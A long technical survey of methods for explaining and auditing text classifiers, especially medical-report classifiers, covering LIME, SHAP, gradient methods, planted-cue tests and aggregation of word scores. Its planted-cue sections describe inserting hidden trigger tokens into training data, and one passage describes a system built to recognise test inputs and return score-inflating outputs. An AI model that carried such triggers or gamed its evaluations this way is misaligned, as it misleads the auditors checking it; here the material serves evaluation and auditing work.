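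Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression produces Shapley values if one drops the λ term and changes the weights. Their version, Kernel SHAP, gives a text with m of its d words left the weight

π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, m) · m · (d − m) ]

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m words out of d. For a ten-word text, the weight is 0.1 when one or nine words remain and about 0.0014 when five remain. LIME, by contrast, gives almost no weight to a nearly empty text. Kernel SHAP's weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between those two outputs. In the toy classifier the scores must therefore sum to 1. Each cue word on its own gives an output of 1, so the regression would fit best with a score of 1 for both, and the closest it can get is 0.5 each. LIME has no such constraint, and its scores need not add up to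 anything.

### Cost and stability on long reports

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same document can give different scores. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores converge as the number of altered texts grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words in the document. Real documents need far fewer altered texts than this worst case, though those with more distinct words still need more.

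Dhaubhadel and colleagues at Los Alamos reran LIME on hundreds of pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens and found that with the default 5,000 altered texts, the explanation of a report changed from one run to the next. Repeatable results required about 50,000, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. Explaining 1,000 reports would take roughly 80 hours with LIME and 50 minutes with gradient times input. At those rates, the 13,000 or so reports for each cancer type in their analysis would have taken about six weeks instead of eleven hours. They also found SHAP too slow. They judged that the explanations from gradient times input compared well with LIME's and used that method for the rest of the study.

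Auditors can use fewer altered texts when the documents are short. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) used 1,000 altered texts per email for LIME and 500 classifier runs for a version of SHAP. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) reviews the many modified versions of LIME and treats stability as one of the main problems they try to solve. No single number of altered texts suits every corpus. With any version, an auditor can choose the number as the Los Alamos team did, by running the method several times on a sample of documents and raising the number of altered texts until the top words stop changing.

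### Unnatural text

Deleting half the words of a report produces text that nobody would write, and the classifier's output on it may reveal little about how it classifies real reports. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) examined this problem using a classifier they had fine-tuned on 467 discharge summaries from kidney-stone patients to predict whether a hospital stay was longer than the median. They wrote a short artificial note about a woman with diabetes and chest pain, and used LIME to generate 500 versions with words removed. The classifier gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One version scored 0.778 even though it had lost "hypertension", "kidney", "chest", "dyspnea" and "troponin", and its laboratory results had been reduced to "CK-".

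Miok and colleagues take this as a fundamental flaw in removal methods, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They do not report the score of the intact note. If the classifier relied on "diabetes" and "nitroglycerin", which both remained in the 0.778 version, its score should not change when other words are removed. The intact note, about 40 words on chest pain, was also unlike the training summaries, which had hundreds of words or more on kidney stones.

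*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* by Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) makes a better argument. Ordinary training does not prepare a classifier for texts with missing words, so its output on them depends partly on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights. Two classifiers that agree on every normal report could therefore give different scores to the words in a report. Hase and colleagues propose a change to the training process that reduces this influence. They also compared five ways of removing words and found that some make the text less like normal text than others do.

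The usual choice is between deleting a word and replacing it with a mask. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that deletion keeps the text looking like ordinary language, while a mask keeps the other words in their positions but is unfamiliar to a model pretrained to write from left to right. However, deletion can also change the meaning while leaving the text fluent. Deleting "non", for example, turns a report of non-small cell carcinoma into one of small cell carcinoma, so the score of "non" measures the effect of changing the diagnosis.

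### Stop words and broken phrases

Miok and colleagues also collected LIME's ten highest-scoring tokens from each of 20 discharge summaries. The most frequent included "no", "and", "Your", numbers and underscores. After they filtered out stop words (common words such as "and") and symbols, the most frequent included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral".

An auditor should keep the unfiltered list, even though the filtered one looks more medical. In these hospital records, underscores replace names and dates that could identify a patient, and a longer stay may well leave more of them. "Your" probably comes from the instructions addressed to the patient. A classifier could use underscores or "your" as a shortcut, and the filter would hide this. "No" also carries meaning, because it negates the finding that follows it.

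Removing the top tokens shows which of them matter better than filtering does. For 20 test summaries, Miok and colleagues deleted LIME's top ten tokens one at a time, starting with the highest, and plotted the classifier's confidence in its original answer. Confidence dropped sharply after the first one or two deletions and levelled off after three or four. Deleting random tokens produced a slower, steadier decline. So LIME found tokens that mattered, but most of each top-ten list had little further effect. An auditor can draw the same curve for a sample of documents and cut the lists where it flattens. Some caution is needed, because the curve can also flatten when a token repeats evidence already deleted and has little effect once the first copy is gone.

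### Scoring phrases instead of words

Removal methods can treat any stretch of text as a single unit, whether it is a word, a phrase, a medical term or a sentence. This avoids a problem with word-level methods, which give a single diagnosis such as "chronic kidney disease" three separate scores, and any of the three words may look unimportant alone.

Larger units also make the altered texts more natural. Rychener et al. (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, measured how far altered texts lay from ordinary ones in a language model's embedding space. The distance was 8.6 after removing words and 4.1 after removing a sentence. Larger units also require fewer runs, because each text has fewer of them. If two redundant cues fall in the same unit, even leave-one-out will find them. In the toy classifier, for example, removing both cue words together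 gives a score of 1. But the auditor cannot tell from a sentence's high score which word the classifier used, so high-scoring sentences need a second pass that scores individual words.

Partition SHAP automatically arranges the tokens in nested groups and divides the credit first between the large groups, then within them. With *CafGa*, a tool by Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), users define the groups themselves and can check the result against deletion curves. In a user study, participants rated explanations made with the tool as more useful than those from Partition SHAP and another automatic method. These ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are more faithful.

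Researchers can also use medical vocabulary to choose the units. In *TT-XAI* (2025), Miok, Škrlj and colleagues again predicted long stays for kidney-stone patients, but let LIME remove only the keyphrases and medical entities that two extraction programs had found in each note. They then deleted the top-scoring terms from 20 correctly classified long-stay notes and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability. A smaller area means that the deleted terms mattered more. The area was 0.668 for the restricted version and 0.742 for ordinary LIME.

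That is a modest gain on a small sample, and the method has a drawback for audits. Because it can remove only medical terms, it can never give a high score to an underscore or to "Your". An auditor who wants the cleaner scores could treat all the text outside the list of medical terms as one extra unit to remove. A high score for that unit would be a sign that the classifier depends on something other than the medical terms.

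### GPT-4o as the explainer

A large language model can guess from a text which words are likely to matter, so it could be used to choose which ones to remove. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*. The classifier was BioLinkBERT, a relative of BERT for biomedical text, fine-tuned to label medical studies as methodologically rigorous or not. The researchers picked 200 studies spread evenly over the range of predicted probabilities, so the sample contained many hard cases. The classifier was right on 70.5% of the sample, compared with 87.9% of its validation set.

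GPT-4o could call a function that masked any tokens it listed and returned the classifier's new output. It first masked each token on its own. In each of the next ten rounds, it chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask, with access to all earlier results. It then scored every token, 20 at a time. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o saw the tokens and the criteria for rigour, and in the other it saw only the tokens' position numbers.

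To compare these scores with Partition SHAP and integrated gradients, the researchers masked the tokens with positive scores, from highest to lowest, and averaged the fall in the probability of "rigorous". They then masked the tokens with negative scores, starting with the lowest, which should raise the probability, and averaged the rise. Higher numbers are better in each column.

| Explainer | All tokens | Positive scores | Negative scores |
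|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, tokens shown | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o did far worse than either established method, and seeing the words barely helped. The negative numbers in the last column mean that masking the tokens it had scored as evidence against rigour lowered the probability of "rigorous" on average. Zhou, Saha and colleagues checked whether it had swapped the signs, but reversing them all made the overall results worse. SHAP and integrated gradients both picked out terms of study design such as "cohort", "randomly" and "blind". GPT-4o counted "pilot" as evidence of rigour, contradicting both the other methods and the criteria human appraisers use.

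The two established methods tied overall, but their scores for individual tokens correlated only moderately (0.37). Part of the difference may come from the baseline for integrated gradients, a text made of padding tokens. The classifier gave this text an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, and such a low starting point can make words that favour rigour look more important than they are.

GPT-4o failed even though it had enough data. The studies averaged about 400 tokens, so it had results from 500 to 700 masked texts for each study, while Partition SHAP needed only 86 for a text of 512 tokens. The single-token results were already leave-one-out scores, so copying them would have given a usable explanation. GPT-4o had to work from hundreds of numbers and write out the scores itself, which cost about $1 per study. A current model might do this better, but it would do better still by writing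 a short program to fit LIME's regression to the same results.

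## Testing a scoring method on a planted shortcut

Attribution methods often disagree. In the "eastwood" example, the L2 norm of the gradient ranked the name first, while gradient times input and LIME ranked it last. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Ordinary documents cannot be used to check which list is right, because nobody knows which words the classifier depends on in them. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted a cue in the training data, so that they knew what the trained classifiers depended on, and checked which methods found the cue.

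### Planting the cue

Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose the kind of shortcut to look for. In the simplest kind, one token fixes the label, so that "#0" always means class 0 and "#1" always means class 1.
2. Copy some training documents at random, insert a randomly chosen cue into each, and set the label to match the cue, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original training set. Also build a test set in which every document contains a cue.
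3. Train one classifier on the enlarged set and a second, clean one of the same design on the original set. Check that they do about equally well on ordinary test documents.
4. Run both on the cue-only test set. The first should be right nearly 100% of the time and the clean one about 50%.
5. Score the tokens of the cue-only documents with every method under test.
6. Count how often the cue tokens come out on top.

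The fourth step establishes the cue as the known answer. The cue was chosen at random, so the rest of the text doesn't help predict the label, as the clean classifier's 50% accuracy confirms. A classifier that labels nearly all the same documents correctly must therefore be using the cue. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, the classifiers with a planted cue all scored at least 99.7%, while the clean ones all scored 50%. Planting the cue lowered accuracy on ordinary documents by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the cue types.

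The team planted three types of cue. The first, a single token, is the easiest to find. In the second, a token in context, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third special token also appears in the document. In the third, an ordered pair, "#0" and "#1" both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. Two-token cues matter because real shortcuts often have several parts. In a film review, for example, "3" means little without "out of 10" after it. For the two-token cues, the team also inserted one of the two tokens into some original documents without changing their labels, so that the classifier would be less likely to treat documents with planted cues differently from the rest.

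### Precision at k and mean rank

Precision at k is the share of cue tokens that a method places among its k highest scores, where k is the number of tokens in the cue:

p@k = (1 / (k · |D|)) Σ |top k tokens ∩ cue tokens|, summed over the |D| test documents

Mean rank is how far down the list, on average, one must read to see the whole cue. Suppose a two-token cue is ranked 1st and 2nd in one document, 1st and 9th in another, and 3rd and 4th in a third. The top two places hold two, one and zero cue tokens, so precision at 2 is 3/6 = 0.5. The last cue token appears at ranks 2, 9 and 4, so the mean rank is 5. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a mean rank of 2.

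Methods with the same precision can have very different mean ranks. A method that always ranks one cue token first and the other near the bottom also has a precision of 0.5, but its mean rank could be in the hundreds on a long document.

### Results on BERT and an LSTM

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. The three datasets were short sentences from film reviews, full IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the range of precision across them. The two-token columns combine both types of two-token cue, and the integrated gradients rows use the logit as the target output.

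| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
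| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.14–0.47 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The L2 norm found nearly every cue in BERT. In the LSTM, it usually found only one token of a two-token cue, and finding both tokens of an ordered pair in IMDB reviews meant reading 50 places down the ranking. Gradient times input found all single-token cues in the LSTM but performed poorly on BERT. The team suggests that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry each layer's input directly past the layer, but did not test this.

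A method that detects a single-token shortcut may still miss one that depends on a pair of tokens. On the LSTM, gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the cue in the IMDB reviews changed from a single token to a token in context. LIME was close to perfect on every single-token test with both the LSTM and BERT, but fell to 0.59 on BERT when the cue in the toxic comments was a token in context.

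Gradient times input fails in another way on BERT. With single-token cues in IMDB reviews, its precision was 0.59 but its mean rank was 106. If the cue ranked first in 59% of reviews, its average rank in the others must have been about 257, which is near the bottom of the ranking for a typical review. The likely reason is that a large negative score puts a token at the end of the list, even though it is as far from zero as a large positive score. An auditor who uses signed scores should therefore read both ends of the list.

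These results come from one training run per classifier, on English text with two classes. The planted cues were also unusually strong, since they always predicted the correct label and appeared in about a sixth of the training documents.

### Settings that change the result

The choice of settings often mattered as much as the choice of method. For single tokens in IMDB reviews, integrated gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.28 with a padding baseline, 0.59 with a zero baseline and 0.99 with a mask baseline. On the Wikipedia comments, switching the target from the logit to the probability cut precision with the mask baseline from 0.69 to 0.27. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference to integrated gradients, but LIME's precision on single tokens in the comments rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when the number of altered texts went from 100 to 1,000.

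LIME also did better on BERT in most tests when it replaced words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the unknown-word token appears during BERT's fine-tuning but the mask token does not.

Such settings had already made some methods look worse than they were. In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported that gradient methods ranked a planted single token first in only 12–13% of short film-review sentences. They had averaged the numbers in each gradient vector, so positive and negative values cancelled out. Bastings and colleagues blame the low figures on this averaging. It explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the averaged version that Bastings and colleagues tested still reached 0.41 on the same dataset.

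### Making the cue the only evidence

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) proposed a stricter way to plant a cue. They replace all the labels in the dataset with random ones, so that nothing in the original text predicts them, and then add a cue that does. Any classifier that does much better than chance must be using the cue. The drawback is that the classifier learns nothing else, whereas a classifier trained on the mixed training set of Bastings and colleagues also has a real task to learn.

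Their text experiments used 12,000 beer reviews. They changed every article to "the" in reviews with a positive label and to "a" in the others. An LSTM with an attention layer then classified more than 97% of the test reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review carried the label. The other half used a single article throughout, chosen at random. When the first half carried the label, one trained model put nearly all its attention on the articles that carried it. But over eleven training runs on such data, all more than 97% accurate, those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. A test on a single trained model can therefore pass or fail by chance.

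The team also tested rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Most selected the articles almost perfectly in the simple version. In the harder one, they often selected articles that carried no information, especially when trained by reinforcement learning. Such a selection is misleading because the classifier, though it receives only the selected words, may not use many of them.

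The team tested LIME, SHAP and gradients only on images, and none of them reliably found the planted change. The methods often detected a watermark more easily when it was present than when the classifier relied on its absence. The team recommends that developers first "dry run" their chosen method on a model guaranteed to use a known feature. For text, the image results are a reason to plant a cue for every class, so that each answer has a word for the method to score.

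### Weaker and more realistic cues

Real shortcuts are usually rarer than the planted ones and sometimes occur with the wrong label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name only in positive IMDB reviews and another's only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, replacing the original actor's name in positive reviews with the "negative" one lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. At 1%, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched its label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

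To test the scoring methods, Eshuijs and colleagues put either the planted name or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews and compared the two names' scores. They measured how well each method separated the names by AUROC, the probability that a planted name scores higher than a random one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and the team's own method both did better than integrated gradients. The team's method adds up how much each token contributes to the label through the model's attention heads. It needs a single run of the model, while LIME used 3,000.

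This design suits weak cues, which would fail the original protocol's 100% check. The random name shows how high an actor's name scores when nothing in particular leads the classifier to use it. Without this comparison, a method could pass by giving all names high scores.

A cue's scores should also fall as its association with the label weakens. In the experiment with "honestly", Zhou, Tang and colleagues found that the word's SHAP scores shrank as they weakened its association with the star rating. An auditor can plant the same cue at several strengths to find the weakest one a method still detects.

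### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A planted cue tests the method on a specially trained copy of the classifier, and the method might do worse on the real one. Two common measures need no planted cue. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define them by removing or keeping the highest-scoring words r of a document x and checking the probability p of the predicted class:

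comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the top words greatly lowers the classifier's confidence, and sufficiency is low when those words alone nearly restore it. If a classifier gives a full review a 0.70 probability of being positive, and that probability is 0.40 without the top words and 0.65 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.05. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

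Both depend on how many words the auditor chooses to remove, but a deletion curve avoids that choice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures how often the label changes instead of how far the probability falls. When it compares scores for single tokens with scores for interactions between tokens, it also alters the same number of tokens for each, because the method that alters more text would otherwise have an advantage.

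Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) report both measures for a BERT film-review classifier in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, using the top 10% of tokens. Comprehensiveness was 0.38 for LIME, 0.26 for integrated gradients, 0.18 for attention and 0.01 for random tokens. Sufficiency was much less informative, because random tokens scored 0.06, which is better than integrated gradients at 0.08 and attention at 0.11. A random tenth of a long review probably contains enough opinion to classify it, so an auditor should always include random scores as a control.

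LIME's lead also calls for some caution because LIME computes its scores by removing words, which is also how the test evaluates them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out that a curve made by removing one word at a time handles redundant evidence badly, as leave-one-out does in the toy classifier. Comprehensiveness can avoid this by removing both cue words at once.

### The objection from unnatural text

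Like the removal methods, these tests run the classifier on unnatural text. Hsia and colleagues showed how far this can distort the results. They trained a second BERT model to recognise whether an input was a whole review, only its top-scoring words, or the review without those words. The combined system sent whole reviews to the original classifier, and for the other two kinds of input it returned whatever probability would give the best score.

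The comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier's answers and explanations for whole reviews stayed the same. The score for random tokens rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the trick. No ordinary classifier is built this way, so the experiment doesn't show that comprehensiveness is usually misleading, but a supplier's good score proves little unless the auditor can inspect how the system handles fragments.

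*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds masked text to fine-tuning so that masks become familiar to the classifier, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses extra fine-tuning to reduce the effect of unfamiliar masks. Both help most when the developer deploys the fine-tuned model, because if the auditor fine-tunes a copy only for the test, the result applies to the copy rather than the deployed model.

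*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) keeps the text natural instead. It masks the top-scoring words and has a second language model fill the gaps with words meant to change the classifier's answer. A scoring method rates higher when fewer words have to be replaced to change the answer. The result depends partly on how well the second model writes replacements.

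### Controlling how much text is kept

A softer test removes each word with a probability that depends on its score. In the sufficiency version, a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying and a word with a score of 0.1 has a 10% chance. The comprehensiveness version reverses these chances. *Noiser* (2025) uses a variant that masks parts of each token's embedding, because removing whole words treats every word on the list as equally important.

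*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* identifies a flaw in this test. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so it appears to preserve the answer better. On IMDB reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, random scores kept an average of 80 words, compared with 18 for integrated gradients. Random scores then beat integrated gradients on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089 (higher is better).

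The proposed correction raises every score to the same power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 keep 1.11 words on average. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which have the same order but keep 1.7 words on average. The test repeats this for shares from 5% to 95% and takes the area under the resulting curve.

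With the correction, every method beat random scores on average for sufficiency on the Llama model. But for comprehensiveness on IMDB reviews, random scores reached 0.412 on Llama, compared with 0.410 for integrated gradients, 0.402 for gradient times input and 0.399 for the plain gradient. On Mistral, a model of similar size, all three methods beat random scores on the same task. On short film-review sentences, the methods beat random scores on Llama mainly when the test kept or removed more than half of the words. The researchers could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words wrongly or the model needed more context.

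The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. But the researchers used its results on these same measures to choose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model, which favours it. The test controls how much text is missing, but it still replaces embeddings with zeros, so the input is not natural.

### What is known about current language models

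An auditor should not assume that the L2 norm will work as well on a large language model as it did on BERT, since the norm of the plain gradient barely beat chance on Llama in the singular-or-plural test. Researchers do not appear to have repeated the full comparison by Bastings and colleagues, with all three types of cue and the same range of settings, on current language models. None of the planted-cue tests above included relevance propagation, which did best on the Llama film-review classifier.

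*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) provides partial results from planting shortcut words in a prompt's worked examples. Masking each word in turn and measuring the change in performance identified the planted words. An auditor can use this version of the test when the classifier is a prompted model that won't be retrained.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested scores for features inside a language model, not for words. It checked whether the scores identified the features changed by a known edit, using 100 pairs of texts that differed by such an edit. SHAP's AUROC was 0.79 when the edit inserted something but 0.52, close to chance, when it removed something. This fits the image results on missing watermarks, but it does not show how well SHAP would find a planted word.

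### A rehearsal for an audit

Suppose a cancer registry wants to audit a classifier of pathology reports and suspects that it uses the wording of particular laboratories. A rehearsal could go as follows:

1. Invent one laboratory phrase for each of two cancer types. Make at least one cue a single token and another a pair that works only in combination, and scatter the parts of the pair through other reports without changing their labels.
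2. Add copied reports with these cues to the training set until it is about 20% larger. Choose the cue at random and let it set the label.
3. Train the registry's own type of classifier on this set, with its usual settings, and train a clean copy without the cues. Continue only if both do about equally well on ordinary reports and the cue-only test separates them, with nearly 100% for the first and chance for the second.
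4. Score the cue-only reports with each candidate method, and treat every baseline, target output and way of reducing a gradient to one number as a separate candidate. Include random scores.
5. Compute precision at k and mean rank, separately for short and long reports and for each cancer type. For signed scores, repeat the count on absolute values.
6. Repeat the training with at least two other random seeds. Then plant the cues in 1% and 0.3% of reports, and compare their scores with those of neutral phrases put in the same places.
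7. Take the best candidate to the real classifier and measure comprehensiveness, removing the same number of words for every method. If it does no better than random scores there, its success on the planted cue has not carried over.

The mean rank also helps decide how many words to keep from each report. If a two-token cue has a mean rank of 12, a list of the top five words will often miss part of it. The registry should record the winning settings with the results, since the same method may fail the test with a different baseline.

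## From single documents to a list of terms for the whole classifier

A scoring method that passes the rehearsal still explains the classifier's predictions only one document at a time. An auditor can't read thousands of highlighted pathology reports, so they have to combine the scores into a list short enough to review. The words at the top of the list depend on which documents the auditor samples and how they combine the scores.

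### Which documents to explain

A random sample consists mostly of common classes and correct answers, while errors and abstentions may depend on different words. Dhaubhadel and colleagues therefore sampled by outcome in their study of cancer pathology reports. They began with reports whose cancer site the classifier had correctly identified as lung or breast, so that confusion about the site would not affect the explanations of histology (the type of tumour). For each site, they kept the four most common histologies and separated the reports the classifier had answered from those on which it abstained. They divided both groups by true and predicted label and took up to 1,000 reports from each combination. For abstentions, they used the class ranked second, after "no answer", as the predicted label.

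The split lets an auditor compare, for example, reports of squamous cell carcinoma that the classifier labelled correctly with reports of adenocarcinoma that it labelled as squamous cell carcinoma, to find which words lead to correct predictions and which lead to errors. The cap of 1,000 keeps common classes from crowding out rare ones. Of the 264,947 breast cancer reports, 73% are labelled ductal carcinoma and only 3.5% mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma.

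The drawback is that the sample no longer has the same proportions as the corpus. A word that appears in 10% of the sampled reports may appear in 1% of all reports in the registry. To estimate how often the classifier relies on a word in practice, the auditor has to weight each group by its size in the corpus.

### Sum or mean

A word can occur several times in one report, with a different score each time. Dhaubhadel and colleagues add these scores up. Positive and negative scores could cancel out, but they found that a word's scores within one report generally have the same sign.

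The choice of rule matters more when combining scores across reports. Suppose "specimen" has a mean score of 0.05 in the 1,000 reports that contain it, and the name of a laboratory has a mean score of 0.9 in the 20 reports that contain it. The sums are 50 and 18, so "specimen" ranks higher by total contribution across the corpus, even though the laboratory's mean is 18 times as large. An auditor looking for a shortcut tied to one laboratory needs the mean over the reports that contain the word, because it measures how strongly the word influences the classifier where it occurs.

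Averaging a word's scores over all reports, including those without the word, ranks words in the same order as summing the scores, because it divides every sum by the same number. The SHAP software ranks features this way, using absolute scores. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers for *Summarize with Caution*. All ten used such rankings, although some knew that the rankings can hide rare features with a strong influence.

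Summing absolute values keeps a word's positive and negative scores from canceling across reports. A word that scores +0.5 in 100 reports and −0.5 in another 100 has a signed sum of 0 and an absolute sum of 100. But the absolute sum doesn't show which class the word supports, so the auditor should keep a separate signed list for each predicted class.

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared rules for combining word scores across documents. They tested two small networks, one that classified the sentiment of review sentences and one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They scored the words with LIME, ranked them across all documents, then deleted words from each document in that order and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. LIME's own global rule takes the square root of the summed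 absolute scores, which gives the same order as the sum. It did only slightly better than deleting words at random, probably because words such as "the" build up large totals from many tiny scores.

Averaging a word's scores over the documents that contain it did much better, but the test was biased towards this method because Van der Linden and colleagues ranked the words and tested the ranking on the same documents. If a word occurs in only one document, its mean is its score there, so the supposedly global ranking partly repeats the explanations of individual documents.

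Another rule favours words whose scores are concentrated in one class. For each word, it takes the square root of the absolute total in each class, converts the results into shares p_c, and computes the entropy H = −Σ p_c log p_c. It then scales the word's importance according to its entropy, from full importance at the lowest entropy to zero at the highest. This rule did best on the 20 newsgroup topics, while the mean did slightly better on sentiment. If there are two classes and the entropies span the full possible range, a word with 90% of its total in one class keeps only 19% of its importance. A laboratory phrase that the classifier links to two cancers could therefore drop off the list.

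### Several rankings side by side

A score of 0.2 may be high in one document and low in another. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by multiplying each absolute score by its share of the document's total before averaging. A score of 0.6 becomes 0.36 in a document whose absolute scores total 1, but 0.12 in one where they total 3. The paper's tests used images, so the benefit for text is uncertain.

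An auditor can also rank features by how often each is among the top three for a prediction. In a model that Okeson and colleagues trained to predict income from census data, capital gains had a higher mean absolute score than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43) but were among the top three features for fewer people (20% against 34%). Seven developers who were shown four such rankings together became less certain about what the model had learned, and five said they would investigate features whose rank changed between lists. An auditor of a text classifier can compare the rankings by sum and by mean in the same way, starting with the words whose ranks differ most.

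Counting important words across documents can also show where a classifier has little useful evidence. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier of hospital safety incidents in *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, and listed the five words that LIME most often marked as important for each of seven incident types. For laboratory tests, the words were "specimen", "lab", "labels", "collection" and "results", and the classifier's F1 score was 0.96. For omissions and errors in diagnosis, they were "warning", "patient", "was", "till" and "late", and its F1 score was 0.40. Common words tend to rank higher in such a count, so "was" may be on the list partly because it is common.

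### The report-by-word matrix

A ranked list does not show which words occur together, which matters because reports that mention two diagnoses may be the kind that cause errors. Dhaubhadel and colleagues kept this information by arranging the explanations in a matrix with one row per report and one column per word.

Their deep abstaining classifier has an extra output class for "no answer". The team trained and tested it on 1,036,784 reports to predict five attributes of a tumour at once, including its histology, which has 599 classes. The US registries require an accuracy of at least 97%. Without abstention, a comparable classifier was right about the histology in 78.6% of reports. With a 97% target, the abstaining classifier was right in 97.45% of the reports it answered, but it abstained on 78.54% of all reports. It abstained on 88% of lung adenocarcinomas and never gave non-small cell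 carcinoma as an answer. Difficult reports don't explain all of these abstentions, because *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* (2024) describes methods that reach 97% while rejecting fewer reports.

The analysis has five steps, which the team carried out on about 13,000 reports for each of the two cancer sites:

1. Score the words of each report with gradient times input, measured from the average embedding. The target is the predicted class or, for an abstention, the second choice.
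2. Add up the scores of word j in report i, and enter the total w_ij in row i and column j.
3. Keep only the words for which Σ_i |w_ij| exceeds a threshold, chosen to keep the matrix manageable.
4. Apply principal component analysis. This finds the weighted combination of columns along which the reports differ most, then the next such combination at right angles to the first, and so on.
5. Plot each report by its position on the first two components. Colour the points by true and predicted class, then again by the diagnostic words in the report.

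For lung cancer, the first two components accounted for 39% and 30% of the variance. The word weights show what each component measures. On the first, "small" had a weight of −0.86 and "squamous" 0.40. On the second, "squamous" had a weight of −0.79 and "adenocarcinoma" 0.49.

These weights explain why reports with conflicting evidence end up in a different place. Take an invented report in which "squamous" scores 0.5 and no other word matters. Its position is 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 on the first component and −0.79 × 0.5 = −0.39 on the second. If the report also contains "small", with a score of −0.2 because it counts against squamous cell carcinoma, the position becomes 0.37 and −0.35. Reports with only "squamous" all lie on one line, and the second word moves this report off it. (The analysis also subtracts each column's average, but that shifts all reports equally.)

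### Four sources of error

In the plot of answered lung cancer reports, the points formed three rays from the centre, one each for adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and small cell carcinoma. Reports lay further out when the scores indicated more evidence in them. Dhaubhadel and colleagues used the positions of the errors to distinguish four causes of error.

Misclassified reports plotted beside a ray contained conflicting evidence, such as "squamous" together with "small". The team read all 29 lung reports that the classifier had wrongly labeled squamous cell carcinoma, and the reports supported this interpretation of the plot.

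Misclassified reports directly on a ray contained words for the predicted class only. The team calls these cases label noise. One breast cancer report described an invasive ductal carcinoma, and the classifier predicted that class, but the label was mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma. Such a label may still be correct, because every report on a tumour gets the same label and the registrar may have relied on other documents. The plot doesn't show whether a label is a coding mistake or is correct but unsupported by the report.

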